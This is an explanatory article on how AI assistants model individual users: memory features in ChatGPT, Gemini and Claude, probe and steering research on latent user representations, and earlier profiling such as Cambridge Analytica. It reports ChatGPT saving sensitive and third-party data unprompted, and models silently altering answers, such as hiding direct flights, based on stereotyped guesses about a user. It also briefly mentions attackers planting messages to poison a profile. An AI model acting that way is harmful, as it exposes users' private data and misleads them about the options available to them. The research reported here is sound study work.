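# AI Models of Individual Users: Accuracy, Privacy, Manipulation, Consent and Auditing

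## What is an AI model of a particular person?

An AI model of a particular person is any representation of that person that an AI system uses to predict or adapt to them. Researchers call it a user model. It can be as simple as one line in a chatbot's memory ("vegetarian, two children") or as complex as a simulation that answers survey questions in someone's place. Online shops, search engines and social networks have kept user models for decades, mostly where users couldn't see them. Assistants built on language models now handle people's letters, health worries and travel plans, so their user models can draw on far more intimate information.

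*User Modeling and User Profiling* (Purificato, Boratto and De Luca, 2024) collects definitions going back to 1999 and concludes that researchers use "user model" and "user profile" interchangeably. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) offers a stricter test based on a representation's role in decisions, regardless of its storage format. Under this test, a database note that someone prefers aisle seats is only memory until the system uses it in a decision, such as which seat to book. It then becomes part of a user model.

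### How facts about a person reach a language model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A company trains it on an enormous body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, then trains it further to work as an assistant that answers questions. After that, the weights normally stay fixed. Chatting with the model does not change them, so the model on its own retains nothing from one conversation to the next.

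Facts about a user therefore usually reach the model through its context window, which is the text it can take into account at one time. The window holds the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and anything else the surrounding software inserts. Its size is limited, and long histories cost money and can make the model miss relevant details, so many developers add retrieval. A program searches stored notes or messages for those relevant to the current request and adds them to the window. Fine-tuning is more involved. The developer trains the model further on chosen examples, such as one person's emails, which, unlike retrieval, changes the model's weights.

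Activations are the numbers the network computes, layer by layer, as it processes a text. They are temporary, and no one sees them unless a researcher records them. They encode information the network has extracted from the text so far, which may include an estimate of who wrote it.

### Four kinds of user model

Doreen Pask, an invented user, is 58 and manages a school kitchen in Hull. She stopped smoking in March and wants to visit her brother Alan, who lives in Calgary and has Parkinson's disease. She talks to an assistant most evenings, but she has never told a chatbot that she owns two flats and lets them out.

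Her stored profile is what the assistant's software has written down about her. It might read "works term time; gave up smoking in March, two lapses since; brother Alan in Calgary, Parkinson's; likes short answers." The software has to keep revising these entries as her life changes, and *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) treats this revision, more than storage, as the real work of memory. Some systems instead store a profile by compressing the person's history into an embedding, a list of numbers that a model can use but a human cannot read. Li and colleagues cite one design that compresses 50 recorded events into 16 such embeddings.

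An internal user representation exists only in a model's activations, so no one wrote it and Doreen cannot open it. Small cues may be enough to produce one. According to *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), a mention of Kwanzaa, the slang phrase "no cap" or a question about playground games may tilt a model's recommendations towards the demographic group that the cue suggests. Doreen's talk of "our Alan" and the school kitchen might lead a model to represent her as a woman past fifty without much money, and it would be wrong about the money. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines what it sets out to extract as the model's estimate of the user, whether or not that estimate fits the facts.

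A model's estimate of a user can change its answer without appearing in it. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes, small classifiers that read an attribute such as age from a model's activations, on an open model from Meta. When they asked about transport to Hawaii, the chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they altered the activations to set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said that no direct flights were available. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that the wording of the conversations alone predicts the same attributes almost as well as the probes do, which makes the probes' high accuracy weaker evidence that the model forms such estimates. This objection doesn't apply to the flight example, which came from changing the activations rather than reading them, but the example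 doesn't show how often a model changes its answers this way without such intervention.

To build a digital twin of Doreen, a researcher would give a language model extensive data about her, perhaps a long interview and several hundred survey answers, and instruct it to answer as she would. A market research firm could then ask the twin about a new brand of oven chips instead of asking Doreen, at any hour and without her knowledge. Some experiments give the model much less data. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), each model received a person's scores on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and had to fill in a questionnaire to match those scores. Only GPT-4 made convincing use of the scores, and only for some traits.

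A model that predicts what will persuade Doreen may contain almost nothing else about her. It could consist of three numbers: the chances that she joins a stop-smoking course after a message about money, one about her brother, and one about lung disease. It can also be a digital twin used for a narrow task. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026) describes giving a language model a participant's background details and up to seven messages that the participant has already rated, then prompting it to predict how the same person will rate a new one, from very poor to very good. The model predicts only the rating, and Doreen could rate a message very good and still smoke.

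One product can contain several of these. When an assistant retrieves Doreen's stored profile into the context window, the text also affects the model's activations, and therefore its internal representation of her. Deleting the profile removes that source of information, but her next message gives the model new cues about her.

### Whose interests are at stake

Doreen is the user. The provider is the company that trains and runs the language model. Often another business deploys the provider's model in its own service, as the travel agency does with the booking assistant Doreen consults about Calgary. Alan is a third party. He never opened an account, but his sister's profile contains his diagnosis.

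These people and companies want different things from the same data. Doreen wants the flight that suits her, while the agency may earn more on some flights than on others. The provider wants her to keep her subscription. No one asked Alan, who presumably wants his illness to stay in the family.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization*, trace much of the conflict to platforms' reasons for building profiles, which are to improve ranking, keep users on the service, and turn visitors into buyers. They contrast these hidden profiles with profiles that an assistant can show in plain language and a user can correct. This is a position paper without experiments, and they do not claim that making profiles readable would solve the problem. An assistant that sees someone's shopping, health and travel together may infer things that no single platform could.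 Advertising also becomes harder to recognise when an assistant presents it as advice.

A single person's interests can also conflict. In March Doreen wanted to stop smoking, but at eleven at night she wants a cigarette. Liu and colleagues ask which version of the user a system should serve, and more data about Doreen would not answer that question.

### From stereotypes to Facebook Likes

User modelling began in the late 1970s. *User Modeling via Stereotypes* (Elaine Rich, 1979) described Grundy, a program that acted as a librarian and suggested novels. Rich did not want it to rely on questioning people, partly because psychologists had found that people were poor sources of information about themselves. Grundy asked new users for a few words describing themselves, which triggered stereotypes, or clusters of traits that tend to occur together. Each stereotype supplied values for traits such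 as taste for romance, on a scale from −5 to 5, with a confidence rating from 0 to 1000. When stereotypes disagreed on a numeric trait, Grundy averaged their values, weighted by confidence. It also recorded the grounds for every assumption.

That record let Grundy trace its mistakes. One man described himself as Jewish, among other things. Grundy inferred that he was politically liberal and offered him a novel about a girl who nearly becomes a nun. When he declined, the program went through its reasons for the choice one by one until it reached the faulty assumption that he cared about the relationship of man to God.

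Rich watched 23 people use the system. They liked the sound of 102 of the 141 books that Grundy chose with its user model (72%), against 54 of 114 books drawn at random (47%). For the random books, Grundy also chose at random which features to mention, whereas it normally chose the features most likely to appeal to that reader. Some of the advantage may therefore have come from how Grundy described the books rather than which books it chose. Several stereotypes could also agree and still be wrong. Grundy assumed that ten users were interested in the conflict between art and science, and nine were. The tenth said he was definitely not, although he fitted three separate stereotypes that predicted the interest.

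Over the following decades, according to Purificato and colleagues, the field moved from asking users about themselves to observing their behavior. Users disliked filling in forms and worried about their privacy, while online shops could see what they clicked and bought. Facebook Likes, the clicks by which users endorse a page, band or brand, proved unusually informative.

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, predicted personal attributes from the Facebook Likes of 58,466 American volunteers, who had about 170 Likes each on average. They recorded which of 55,814 different Likes each user had, compressed this table to 100 dimensions for most attributes, and fitted a regression to predict each attribute from those dimensions. They tested the predictions on people left out of the fitting. The model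 correctly distinguished gay from straight men in 88% of cases, African Americans from Caucasian Americans in 95%, and Democrats from Republicans in 85%. Few of the predictive Likes were obviously related to the attribute they predicted. For example, fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay page, and liking curly fries was among the best predictors of high intelligence.

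Those percentages measure how often the model correctly tells which is which when given one person from each group. Picking individuals out of a crowd is much harder. About 4.3% of the men in the sample counted as gay. A score of 88% roughly allows a cut-off that correctly flags 80% of them and wrongly flags 20% of the other men. Among 1,000 men, it would flag about 34 of the 43 gay men and about 191 of the 957 others, so about 85% of its flags would be wrong.

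For personality, the researchers reported correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Likes predicted openness at 0.43, close to the test-retest correlation of 0.50 between people's own scores when they took the questionnaire twice. For the other traits, the predictions reached roughly half the test-retest correlation.

Two years later, *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) compared the method with the judgements of people who knew the volunteers. With 86,220 volunteers, the computer's judgements correlated with the volunteers' questionnaire scores at 0.56, and those of Facebook friends at 0.49. According to *Facebook's Infection*, the University of Cambridge's announcement of the study, the computer needed 10 Likes to do better than a work colleague, 70 for a friend or flatmate, 150 for a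 parent or sibling and 300 for a spouse.

The comparison was not quite even. The friends and relatives filled in a 10-item form, while the volunteers had answered 100 items about themselves. The volunteers' self-descriptions also served as the correct answers, so a wife who saw her husband more clearly than he saw himself would have been scored as less accurate. Rich had worried about this weakness in self-report. However, the computer's judgements predicted some outcomes, from a set that included drug use and physical health, better than the self-ratings did, which partly answers the objection.

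Later reviews that pooled many studies found lower correlations. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites one by Azucar and colleagues, which found correlations between 0.29 and 0.40 for the five traits, and another by Marengo and Montag, which found an average of about 0.3. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences between people that a prediction accounts for, which is 31% for a correlation of 0.56 and 9% for 0.3.

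### Cambridge Analytica

The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, part of the SCL group, made this kind of prediction notorious. Its business was microtargeting, or tailoring a persuasive message to the recipient's known traits. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020), described what happened in a closing letter to Parliament. Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at the University of Cambridge, ran a personality quiz as a Facebook app, which about 300,000 people used. The app also collected data on their Facebook friends, and Facebook estimated that as many as 87 million people were affected in total. Kogan's company passed data or scores on about 30 million American voters to SCL, which matched them with electoral and consumer records by name, date of birth and location. SCL then scored voters on partisanship and other leanings to find clusters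 of similar people whom campaigns could target with advertising.

The firm claimed in its marketing to have over 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults, which the ICO thought was an exaggeration. A 2015 inventory lists 10 psychological data points for each of 30 million people. The firm's methods came mostly from free, widely used software libraries. Its models had some success with people whose data had been used to build them, but the ICO judged their accuracy on anyone else to be "likely much lower", and internal messages showed that some of the firm's staff were sceptical. Investigators could not establish which of Kogan's data, if any, went into a specific part of a campaign. They examined how the firm handled data and did not measure whether its advertisements changed anyone's vote.

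### Accuracy, influence and legitimacy

Facebook paid a £500,000 penalty, and SCL's director Alexander Nix was banned from running a company for seven years. Neither sanction required proof that the profiles were accurate or that the advertising worked.

Accuracy is how well a model's predictions fit the person. Influence is how far someone can change what that person thinks or does by using the model, and legitimacy is whether they were justified in building or using it. We can infer little about one of these from another. An assistant may have a record of the exact dates when a user smoked, yet have no effect on whether she smokes. A well-written leaflet that contains no information about her may persuade her and thousands of strangers to quit.

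An inaccurate model can also harm the person it describes. If the travel agency's assistant wrongly infers that Doreen is short of money and falsely tells her that there is no direct flight, she will spend half a day changing planes when she could easily have afforded to fly direct, and she will not find out why. Kosinski and colleagues warned in 2013 that predictions could endanger a person's well-being, freedom or even life "even if incorrect". They were thinking of cases like that of an American retailer that used shopping records to infer which customers were pregnant and sent them offers. In a family that would not accept an unmarried daughter's pregnancy, vouchers for maternity clothes could endanger a daughter who is not pregnant. With a more accurate model, the retailer would not send her the vouchers, but it would still expose a daughter who is pregnant.

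## How do assistants build and keep a profile of their user?

Before a stored profile can affect an answer, a person or program has to write it, keep it up to date and choose which parts to put into the context window.

### From a remark to a changed answer

In June, Doreen asks her assistant about flights to Calgary and adds, "Nothing overnight, I can't sleep sitting up." The model has instructions to pick out details that may matter later, so while answering her it writes a note: "Visiting her brother in Calgary in August. Avoids overnight flights." The software saves the note under her account. In September, a background program changes the first sentence to "Visited her brother in Calgary in August" and leaves the second unchanged.

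The following January she asks for the cheapest flights to Boston at Easter. The software searches her notes, finds the one about overnight flights and adds it to the context window with her question. The model then leaves out an overnight return that would have saved her £90. She may want this, but unless the answer mentions the note, she won't know that the model left out a flight because of a remark from June.

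### ChatGPT, from saved notes to "Dreaming"

In February 2024 the programmer Willison (2024) got ChatGPT to print the hidden instructions for its new memory feature. According to the instructions, whatever the model wrote to a tool called "bio" would reappear in later conversations under the heading "model set context".

OpenAI launched these saved notes in April 2024, according to *Dreaming*, its announcement of its current system. ChatGPT wrote them only during a conversation, and they tended to become outdated. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that goes through a user's past chats and compiles what may be useful later, including things the user mentioned only in passing. This supplemented the saved notes until June 2026, when OpenAI launched a version that can work without them. The new version keeps a prose profile under headings such as work,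 hobbies and travel, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, and revises it as time passes. Once a trip is over, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

The Decoder also gives the results of OpenAI's own tests. ChatGPT correctly used a fact about the user in 41.5% of cases with the 2024 system, 67.9% with the 2025 system and 82.8% with the new one. On questions whose answer depends on the passage of time, the score rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1%, so the new system still fails about a quarter of them. The tests measure whether ChatGPT makes good use of what a user has told it, not how often the profile contains a conclusion the user would reject.

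ChatGPT users can read and correct a summary of their profile, but OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says the summary doesn't include everything ChatGPT remembers. It may leave out details that are less relevant, "unsuitable for the summary", or drawn from sources that ChatGPT does not display individually. The profile may therefore contain mistakes that users can't find by reading the summary. ChatGPT can also list the chats, files or emails that contributed to an answer, but OpenAI warns that this list may be incomplete too.

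### What ChatGPT saved about its users

Under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, people can demand a copy of the data a company holds about them. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Das and colleagues (2026) used this right to study the notes ChatGPT saves about its users. They recruited 80 regular users, nearly all in Europe and the United States, who requested their records and donated them. The records of 65 users contained a total of 2,050 notes.

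Only 84 notes (4%) followed an explicit request to remember, store or forget something. ChatGPT created the rest on its own. The researchers identified requests by phrases such as "remember" and "add to memory". They may have missed some, because the phrases they list are English and 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages. Even so, the result seems at odds with OpenAI's later statement that saved notes rely on "strong cues", since its example of such a cue is an instruction to remember something.

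The researchers had GPT-4o, a language model, label the notes. It found personal data as the GDPR defines it in 28% of them, and data in the law's specially protected categories, most often health, in 7%. Of the 65 users, 35 had at least one note of the protected kind, although OpenAI's policy was that ChatGPT should not save such information unless asked. The 28% is uncertain, because when two of the researchers labelled a sample of 100 notes themselves, they agreed with GPT-4o only 74% of the time. The GDPR also defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, which arguably covers even "prefers short answers" once it is stored under someone's account. The figure is therefore better read as a rough estimate of the share of notes with an obvious personal detail, such as a name or a job.

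GPT-4o found psychological information, a category that includes preferences and goals, in 52% of the notes. Nearly three-quarters of these notes recorded a desire, and 14% recorded an emotion. Most were less intimate than the category's name suggests, but some were intimate, such as one about a user's fear of failure in making career decisions.

Dash and colleagues also report that 84% of the notes were directly grounded in what users had said, but this figure is the average share of a note's words that also appeared somewhere in the user's current conversation or in earlier notes. The overlap with only the message that triggered the note was 47%. Earlier notes are a weak check, since ChatGPT wrote them and could have repeated its own mistake. In a more informative test, GPT-4o judged that users had stated 77% of the notes directly or in other words, and that another 14% followed logically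 from what they had said. It rated 9% as weakly supported or unsupported, although some of these may have come from uploaded files that it could not access. One user had asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT noted that the user likes Nirvana. The guess is reasonable, but the user might have been choosing music for a friend.

The researchers built Attribution Shield to give users some warning. It predicts what ChatGPT might save from a message and suggests a less personal wording. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" They tested the rewording on about 36 messages. GPT-4o rated the new version more private in at least 94% of cases, and two of the researchers thought around nine in ten of the resulting answers were still as useful. But OpenAI would still receive the question from the same account, so someone who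 asks about quitting cannabis every night for a month would reveal much the same thing even with impersonal wording.

Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* is a larger but rougher analysis of 12,112 notes from 766 donated accounts, including those of users in India, Brazil and Pakistan. GPT-5 labelled the notes, and Garimella calls the work a first pass that may contain errors. The analysis found signs of an explicit request in only 0.6% of the notes, which makes it less likely that missed requests explain the 96% in the smaller study.

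About 65% of the notes contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a way of working, but 84 held highly sensitive material. ChatGPT had saved a database username and password that one student typed in while asking for homework help. Another 703 notes, or 5.8%, identified people other than the user, such as children, former partners and colleagues, and more than a quarter of the users had at least one such note. Alan's diagnosis in Doreen's profile is also information about someone other than the user.

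Both analyses cover saved notes, not the prose profiles that Dreaming compiles. Those profiles combine many conversations, so they can involve more inference than a note written in response to one message.

### Gemini and Claude

Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude also keep profiles, but these differ in what they contain and how much the user can see. The comparison below draws on OpenAI's help page, Google's equivalent, and Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*. For Gemini, it also uses two accounts of newer features, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) and *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* (Keverenge, 2026).

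| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user can read | A prose summary that may be incomplete | A summary in categories, with a history of changes | A list of topics, each of which opens as a short text |
| Material besides chats | Files, and connected apps such as Gmail | Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, Search, Maps and YouTube, if connected | Tasks that its agent, Cowork, carries out in the cloud |
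| Health and other sensitive topics | May appear if the user mentions them | Gemini "aims to avoid" unprompted assumptions about them | Not saved unless the user opts in |
| After the user deletes a chat | Separately saved notes remain | Connected apps may still hold the fact | Notes made from the chat remain |

Claude's memory is on by default for individual accounts and off by default for organisations on Team and Enterprise plans. Gemini's memory of past chats is also on by default, according to heise online's *Google AI Gemini now automatically remembers past chatbot conversations*. But Google leaves access to mail, calendars and photos off until the user connects those apps, and in March 2026 it offered this personalisation only to paying adults in the United States. The new memory summary officially has the same limits, but in November Keverenge found it working on a free account outside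 the country.

OpenAI and Anthropic have moved in opposite directions. ChatGPT began with separate notes and now compiles a profile in the background. Claude used to compile a summary of the user's chats every 24 hours and now saves individual topics during the conversation. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* promises that users can see everything Claude remembers and edit or delete any of it, which is more than OpenAI promises. Separate notes are easier to check, but a compiled profile can combine things the user said months apart.

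Anthropic also bars Claude from saving government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history or immigration status, even if the user asks. Claude leaves out other sensitive topics by default, but the scope of this rule is less clear. Anthropic gives "your health" as an example, but also lists the people in a user's life among the things Claude remembers, and does not say whether Claude should save the fact that a user's brother has Parkinson's disease.

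### Profiles built from everything on the screen

Chats are a narrow source of information about a user. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that can learn from anything a person does on a computer. The paper also describes the stages of building a profile in more detail than the companies do.

The system takes in emails, notifications or screenshots and first tries to filter out anything the user would not expect it to record, such as bank passwords. A language model then writes statements about the user, each with its reasoning, a confidence rating from 1 to 10 and links to the evidence. (Rich's Grundy program recorded its reasons in a similar way in 1979.) Next, the system searches for older statements on the same subject. It favours recent ones by multiplying each search score by e^(−2αt), where t is the statement's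 age in days and α is a decay rate that the model sets for each statement. At α = 0.1, a week-old statement keeps about a quarter of its score. Finally, the model uses related statements to revise one another. For example, it combined a statement that the user looked at ice cream recipes while writing with another that he sent some to a colleague during a meeting. Both had a confidence of 6, and the model concluded with a confidence of 10 that he was "regularly distracted by ice cream recipes".

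Eighteen people ran the system on their last 200 emails and marked 76% of a sample of its statements as correct. A version that neither searched for older statements nor revised them scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. However, participants preferred the full system's statements when they ranked them side by side.

Searching improved the confidence ratings, which the researchers scored by the average squared gap between the system's confidence and the truth. Lower scores are better, and always giving 50% would score 0.25. The full system scored 0.17, against 0.36 for a version that revised statements without searching the whole collection. In a second trial, five people let the system watch their screens for five days. They marked 79% of the statements as correct, but the confidence score was 0.28, slightly worse than always giving 50%. The researchers attributed this to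 the system having too little confidence in true statements.

Some of the correct statements were things people might not choose to tell an assistant, such as that a participant was unhappy in their job. All five participants were acquaintances of the researchers or of their acquaintances, and one said they would never have installed the system without knowing and trusting its maker.

### What memory is good for and how it goes wrong

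Memory helps most when a good answer depends on details that are tedious to repeat. In one of OpenAI's examples, someone asks what they need to buy to use automatic flash underwater. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a long checklist and leaves the user to work out which parts are compatible. When it has the user's camera, housing and both flash units in memory, it names the part to buy and warns that probably no single trigger will work fully with both flashes. Woodward, a Google vice-president, describes Gemini finding his number plate in a photograph while he stood in a tyre shop.

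Companies naturally choose flattering examples. Participants in the five-person trial also tried an assistant that used the profile to offer help without being asked. One was delighted with a plan for her move that took account of her budget, flatmate and moving date. But participants rated only a quarter of the suggestions as strong or excellent, and in another fifth the assistant had the right idea but failed to carry it out. Two of the five wanted to keep using the assistant.

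The simplest failure is that a stored fact goes out of date. In OpenAI's example, a user who has returned from Singapore asks for a takeaway that is still open and gets a list of places in Singapore. Automatic revision is meant to prevent this, but it can also change things the user wanted to stay fixed. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user complains that the replacement was disruptive because they had used saved notes as settings rather than as casual personalisation.

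Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* points out that users can quickly spot a wrong fact they once stated, but a wrong assumption may shape every later answer without their noticing. Woodward warns that Gemini may infer from hundreds of photographs of someone at a golf course that they love golf, when they go because they love their son. More photographs from the same course would strengthen the mistake. Gemini may also connect unrelated topics or fail to account for a divorce.

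A profile can also include information from what other people write. One participant in the email study had received a phishing message, and the system recorded its contents as the participant's own interest with fairly high confidence. Shaikh and colleagues warn that an attacker could deliberately send messages to alter someone's profile, which would affect every application that relies on it.

### Correcting, deleting and moving a profile

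All three companies let users correct what the assistant remembers and hold temporary conversations that do not add to it. Removing a fact completely is harder because it may be stored in several places. Suppose Doreen wants ChatGPT to forget that she smoked. "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring it up but does not delete the source. If she deletes the chat, a separately saved note may remain. OpenAI tells users to remove the information from the memory summary, saved notes, current and archived chats, files and connected apps. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted notes for up to 30 days. For Gemini, Google tells users to delete every chat that contains the fact and disconnect the app it came from, since either could supply it again.

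The effect of switching memory off also differs between assistants. If Doreen turns ChatGPT's memory off and later turns it back on, ChatGPT may build new memories from any chats still in her history. Claude never adds conversations that took place while its memory was paused.

Users can also take a profile with them when they change assistants. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* gives users a prompt that asks their old assistant to list everything it has stored or learned about them, word for word where possible. The user pastes the answer into Claude, which turns it into new entries. Anthropic calls the feature experimental and warns that Claude may drop personal details unrelated to work. The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini update makes it easy to import memories* reports that Google borrowed the approach in March 2026. *Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026) announced that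 Gemini users could also upload their full chat history. According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, the company uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training AI models. As of April 2026, Google did not offer the feature in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, so Doreen could not have used it from Hull.

The copied list depends on the old assistant's answer, which may leave things out. It can also include conclusions without their evidence. If the user copies "likes Nirvana" into Claude without the request for similar bands that prompted it, neither Claude nor the user can easily tell that it began as a guess.

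## Do language models also form an unwritten picture of the user?

If Doreen deletes every note about herself, switches memory off and starts a new conversation, the assistant has only the words she types, but those may be enough to change its answers. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar. A model may quote the rate for the euro, even though the user never named a country and no software recorded one. If the user had mentioned Shibuya Crossing in Tokyo, the model would have quoted the rate for the yen.

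Training encourages language models to form an unwritten picture of the user. A guess about the author helps a model predict the next word of a text, since a retired miner and a teenager would finish many sentences differently. Companies then train the model further on people's ratings of its answers. People tend to prefer answers that suit them, so, as Choi and colleagues point out, this stage also rewards the model for estimating who is asking.

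Switching off memory does not stop a model from forming such an estimate of the user. The estimate exists only in the model's activations, so researchers have to read the activations to learn what it contains.

### How a probe reads activations and changes them

Llama-2-Chat-13B is the Meta model behind the dashboard that Chen, Wu and colleagues built in 2024. At each of its layers, a list of 5,120 numbers represents each word or piece of a word. A linear probe turns one such list, h, into a guess about the user. For each possible answer the probe has its own list of weights, w, and it computes a score:

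score = w · h + b

The dot means multiplying each activation by the matching weight and adding the results. The constant b is also learned. The probe's prediction is the answer with the highest score.

In a simplified example with three activations instead of 5,120 and no constants, h might be (2, −1, 3). If the weights for "low socioeconomic status" are (1, 0, 1), that answer scores 5. If the weights for "high" are (0, 2, 1), that answer scores 1, so the probe predicts "low". To find good weights, researchers record activations from conversations whose users they can label. They then adjust the probe's weights, leaving the language model unchanged, until the right answer usually scores highest, and test the probe on conversations they held back.

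Steering uses the same weights to alter the activations. The researcher multiplies the weights for the desired answer by a chosen strength, N, and adds the result to h. If N = 2 and the desired answer is "high", h changes from (2, −1, 3) to (2, 3, 5). "High" now scores 11 and "low" scores 7. The remaining layers use the altered numbers, so the model may reply differently to the same words from the user.

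### A dashboard for the unwritten profile

Researchers had already used probes to extract facts about people who wrote reviews and social media posts. Chen, Wu and colleagues did the same for the users of a chatbot and displayed the results on the screen. They trained probes for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status on conversations in which language models played users with those attributes.

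Each attribute had reading probes and control probes. The reading probes used the model's activations at the end of an added, unfinished sentence such as "I think the age of this user is". The control probes used the activations at the end of the user's own message and supplied the directions for steering the model. A panel beside the chat displayed the estimates as the conversation went on and let users change them.

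In a small user study, participants liked seeing the estimates. The panel helped them notice biased answers and made them feel more in control. But people could feel this way even if the panel displayed the wrong thing, so its value depends on whether the probes measure something the model uses.

### What the words alone give away

Viegas (2024), one of the dashboard's designers, asked in the slides for a talk whether the probes had found "a world model or a word model". Given the message "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", the socioeconomic probe predicts that the user is wealthy. The probe may have detected the language model's estimate of the user, or only the word "Rolls-Royce".

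Two years later, the re-analysis in *How High Is 0.6?* quantified the doubt by comparing the published probes with a simple classifier that uses words, word pairs and short runs of letters, without any language model. The last column gives the score for always choosing the most common answer.

| Attribute | Reading probe | Control probe | Wording alone | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
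| Age | 98% | 96% | 98% | 25% |
| Gender | 94% | 91% | 92% | 50% |
| Education | 96% | 93% | 97% | 33% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 95% | 96% | 33% |

The differences between the reading probes and the wording classifier are within the margin of error. The network computes its activations from the text, so a probe can probably recover whatever the text reveals, whether or not the network uses it to estimate who is writing. These texts revealed a lot about the attribute because the language models had written them to do so. When the classifier was trained on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested on ones written by Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, which suggests that it had learned GPT-3.5's style as well as cues about the user.

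*How High Is 0.6?* concludes that the accuracies neither establish nor rule out a user model, and that a proper test needs conversations whose wording does not reveal the attribute. No test can remove every cue, because a chatbot has only wording to go on, but researchers can test a probe on cues that played no part in its training. The re-analysis did this with a different set of probes, for whether a statement is true. After training on comparisons of numbers, the wording classifier scored 49% on Spanish–English translations, no better than chance, while the published probes reached 97%. The dashboard's probes have no comparable result.

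### Whether steering survives the objection

Steering avoids part of the problem because the user's words stay the same. Steering along the direction for low socioeconomic status removed the direct flights to Hawaii from the chatbot's answer, so the later layers of the network clearly respond to that direction.

It is less clear what the direction represents. The control probes learned it from conversations full of words that rich and poor characters use, so adding it may have much the same effect as adding "we're on a tight budget" to the request. A model could respond to that phrase without forming any broader estimate of the user. Doreen would lose her direct flight in either case, so the result doesn't prove that the model had judged her to be poor.

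The strength of the push, set by N, also matters. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) found in *Reading Between the Prompts* that as N rose, answers referred to the chosen group more and more, until they became malformed and contained only the group's name. A push that changes an answer therefore shows what the network can be made to do, which may differ from what it does with an ordinary message.

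In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) used causal mediation analysis, which tests whether one thing affects another through an intermediate step. They first measured how changing a user's attributes in the input changes the internal representation, then how changes in that representation affect the output. They found that the representation played a causal role in every chatbot they tested. This is better evidence than steering alone because it starts with changes in the representation that the input produces. They call the analysis delicate because other differences between the inputs can also affect the answer.

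The steering results are therefore still evidence that these directions influence what a chatbot writes. They do not show that a direction represents the user rather than the topic, or how accurately a probe can read it in a normal conversation.

### Stereotypes that outweigh what users say

Neplenbroek and colleagues designed their 2025 experiments to separate what users state about themselves from what their interests suggest. They trained probes only on users' introductions, some of which stated an attribute, such as being 16 years old, while others gave no personal information. They then simulated 14,000 conversations with three small open models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. In each conversation, the user asked for advice about six foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that were neutral or stereotypically associated with some group.

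This design partly addresses the wording objection. The probes' training data never paired miso soup with the label "Asian", so the association had to come from the language model. After six rounds of stereotypically Asian topics, the probe on Gemma classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. On Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%.

The probes were less reliable in neutral conversations, which gave no clues about the user. The probes on Llama and Gemma drifted towards classifying the user as a child, which surprised the researchers. The researchers also took the activations after inserting a sentence such as "I think the race of this user is", which may have prompted the network to make an inference it would not otherwise have made.

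Some of the inferences showed up in ordinary answers. When asked for a story about a festival "from my culture" after stereotypically Asian topics had come up, Llama included Korean street food and K-pop. But when simulated users directly asked the models to state their race, gender, age or status, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of cases.

Stating an identity helps a model identify the user correctly, but the model can still infer a different identity from stereotypes. The researchers had some users state one identity and then discuss interests associated with another. On Llama, the probe gave the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of these conversations. For some combinations on Gemma, including white and non-binary users, it identified the stereotyped group in 56% to 74% of conversations and the stated group in only 24% to 39%. The effect on the answers was smaller. When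 a request called for an assumption about the user, only Gemma consistently mentioned the stereotyped group more often, and only for gender, where such mentions rose by 8 to 26 percentage points.

Steering could correct the mistake when the user had stated an identity. Pushing the activations towards that identity made it the model's most likely description of the user in at least 77% of conversations, and in all of them for many groups. When the user had not stated an identity, the researchers pushed towards "no information". This mostly failed, and answers often mentioned the stereotyped group more. A control that lets Doreen replace a wrong guess may therefore be easier to build than one that stops the model from guessing.

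### Real conversations give weaker signals

A user who asks about six stereotyped interests in a row is convenient for an experiment but unusual. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) studied real people's conversations with chatbots, and what those people reported about themselves, in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*. One of their two datasets, PRISM, has 8,011 conversations by 1,500 people from 75 countries.

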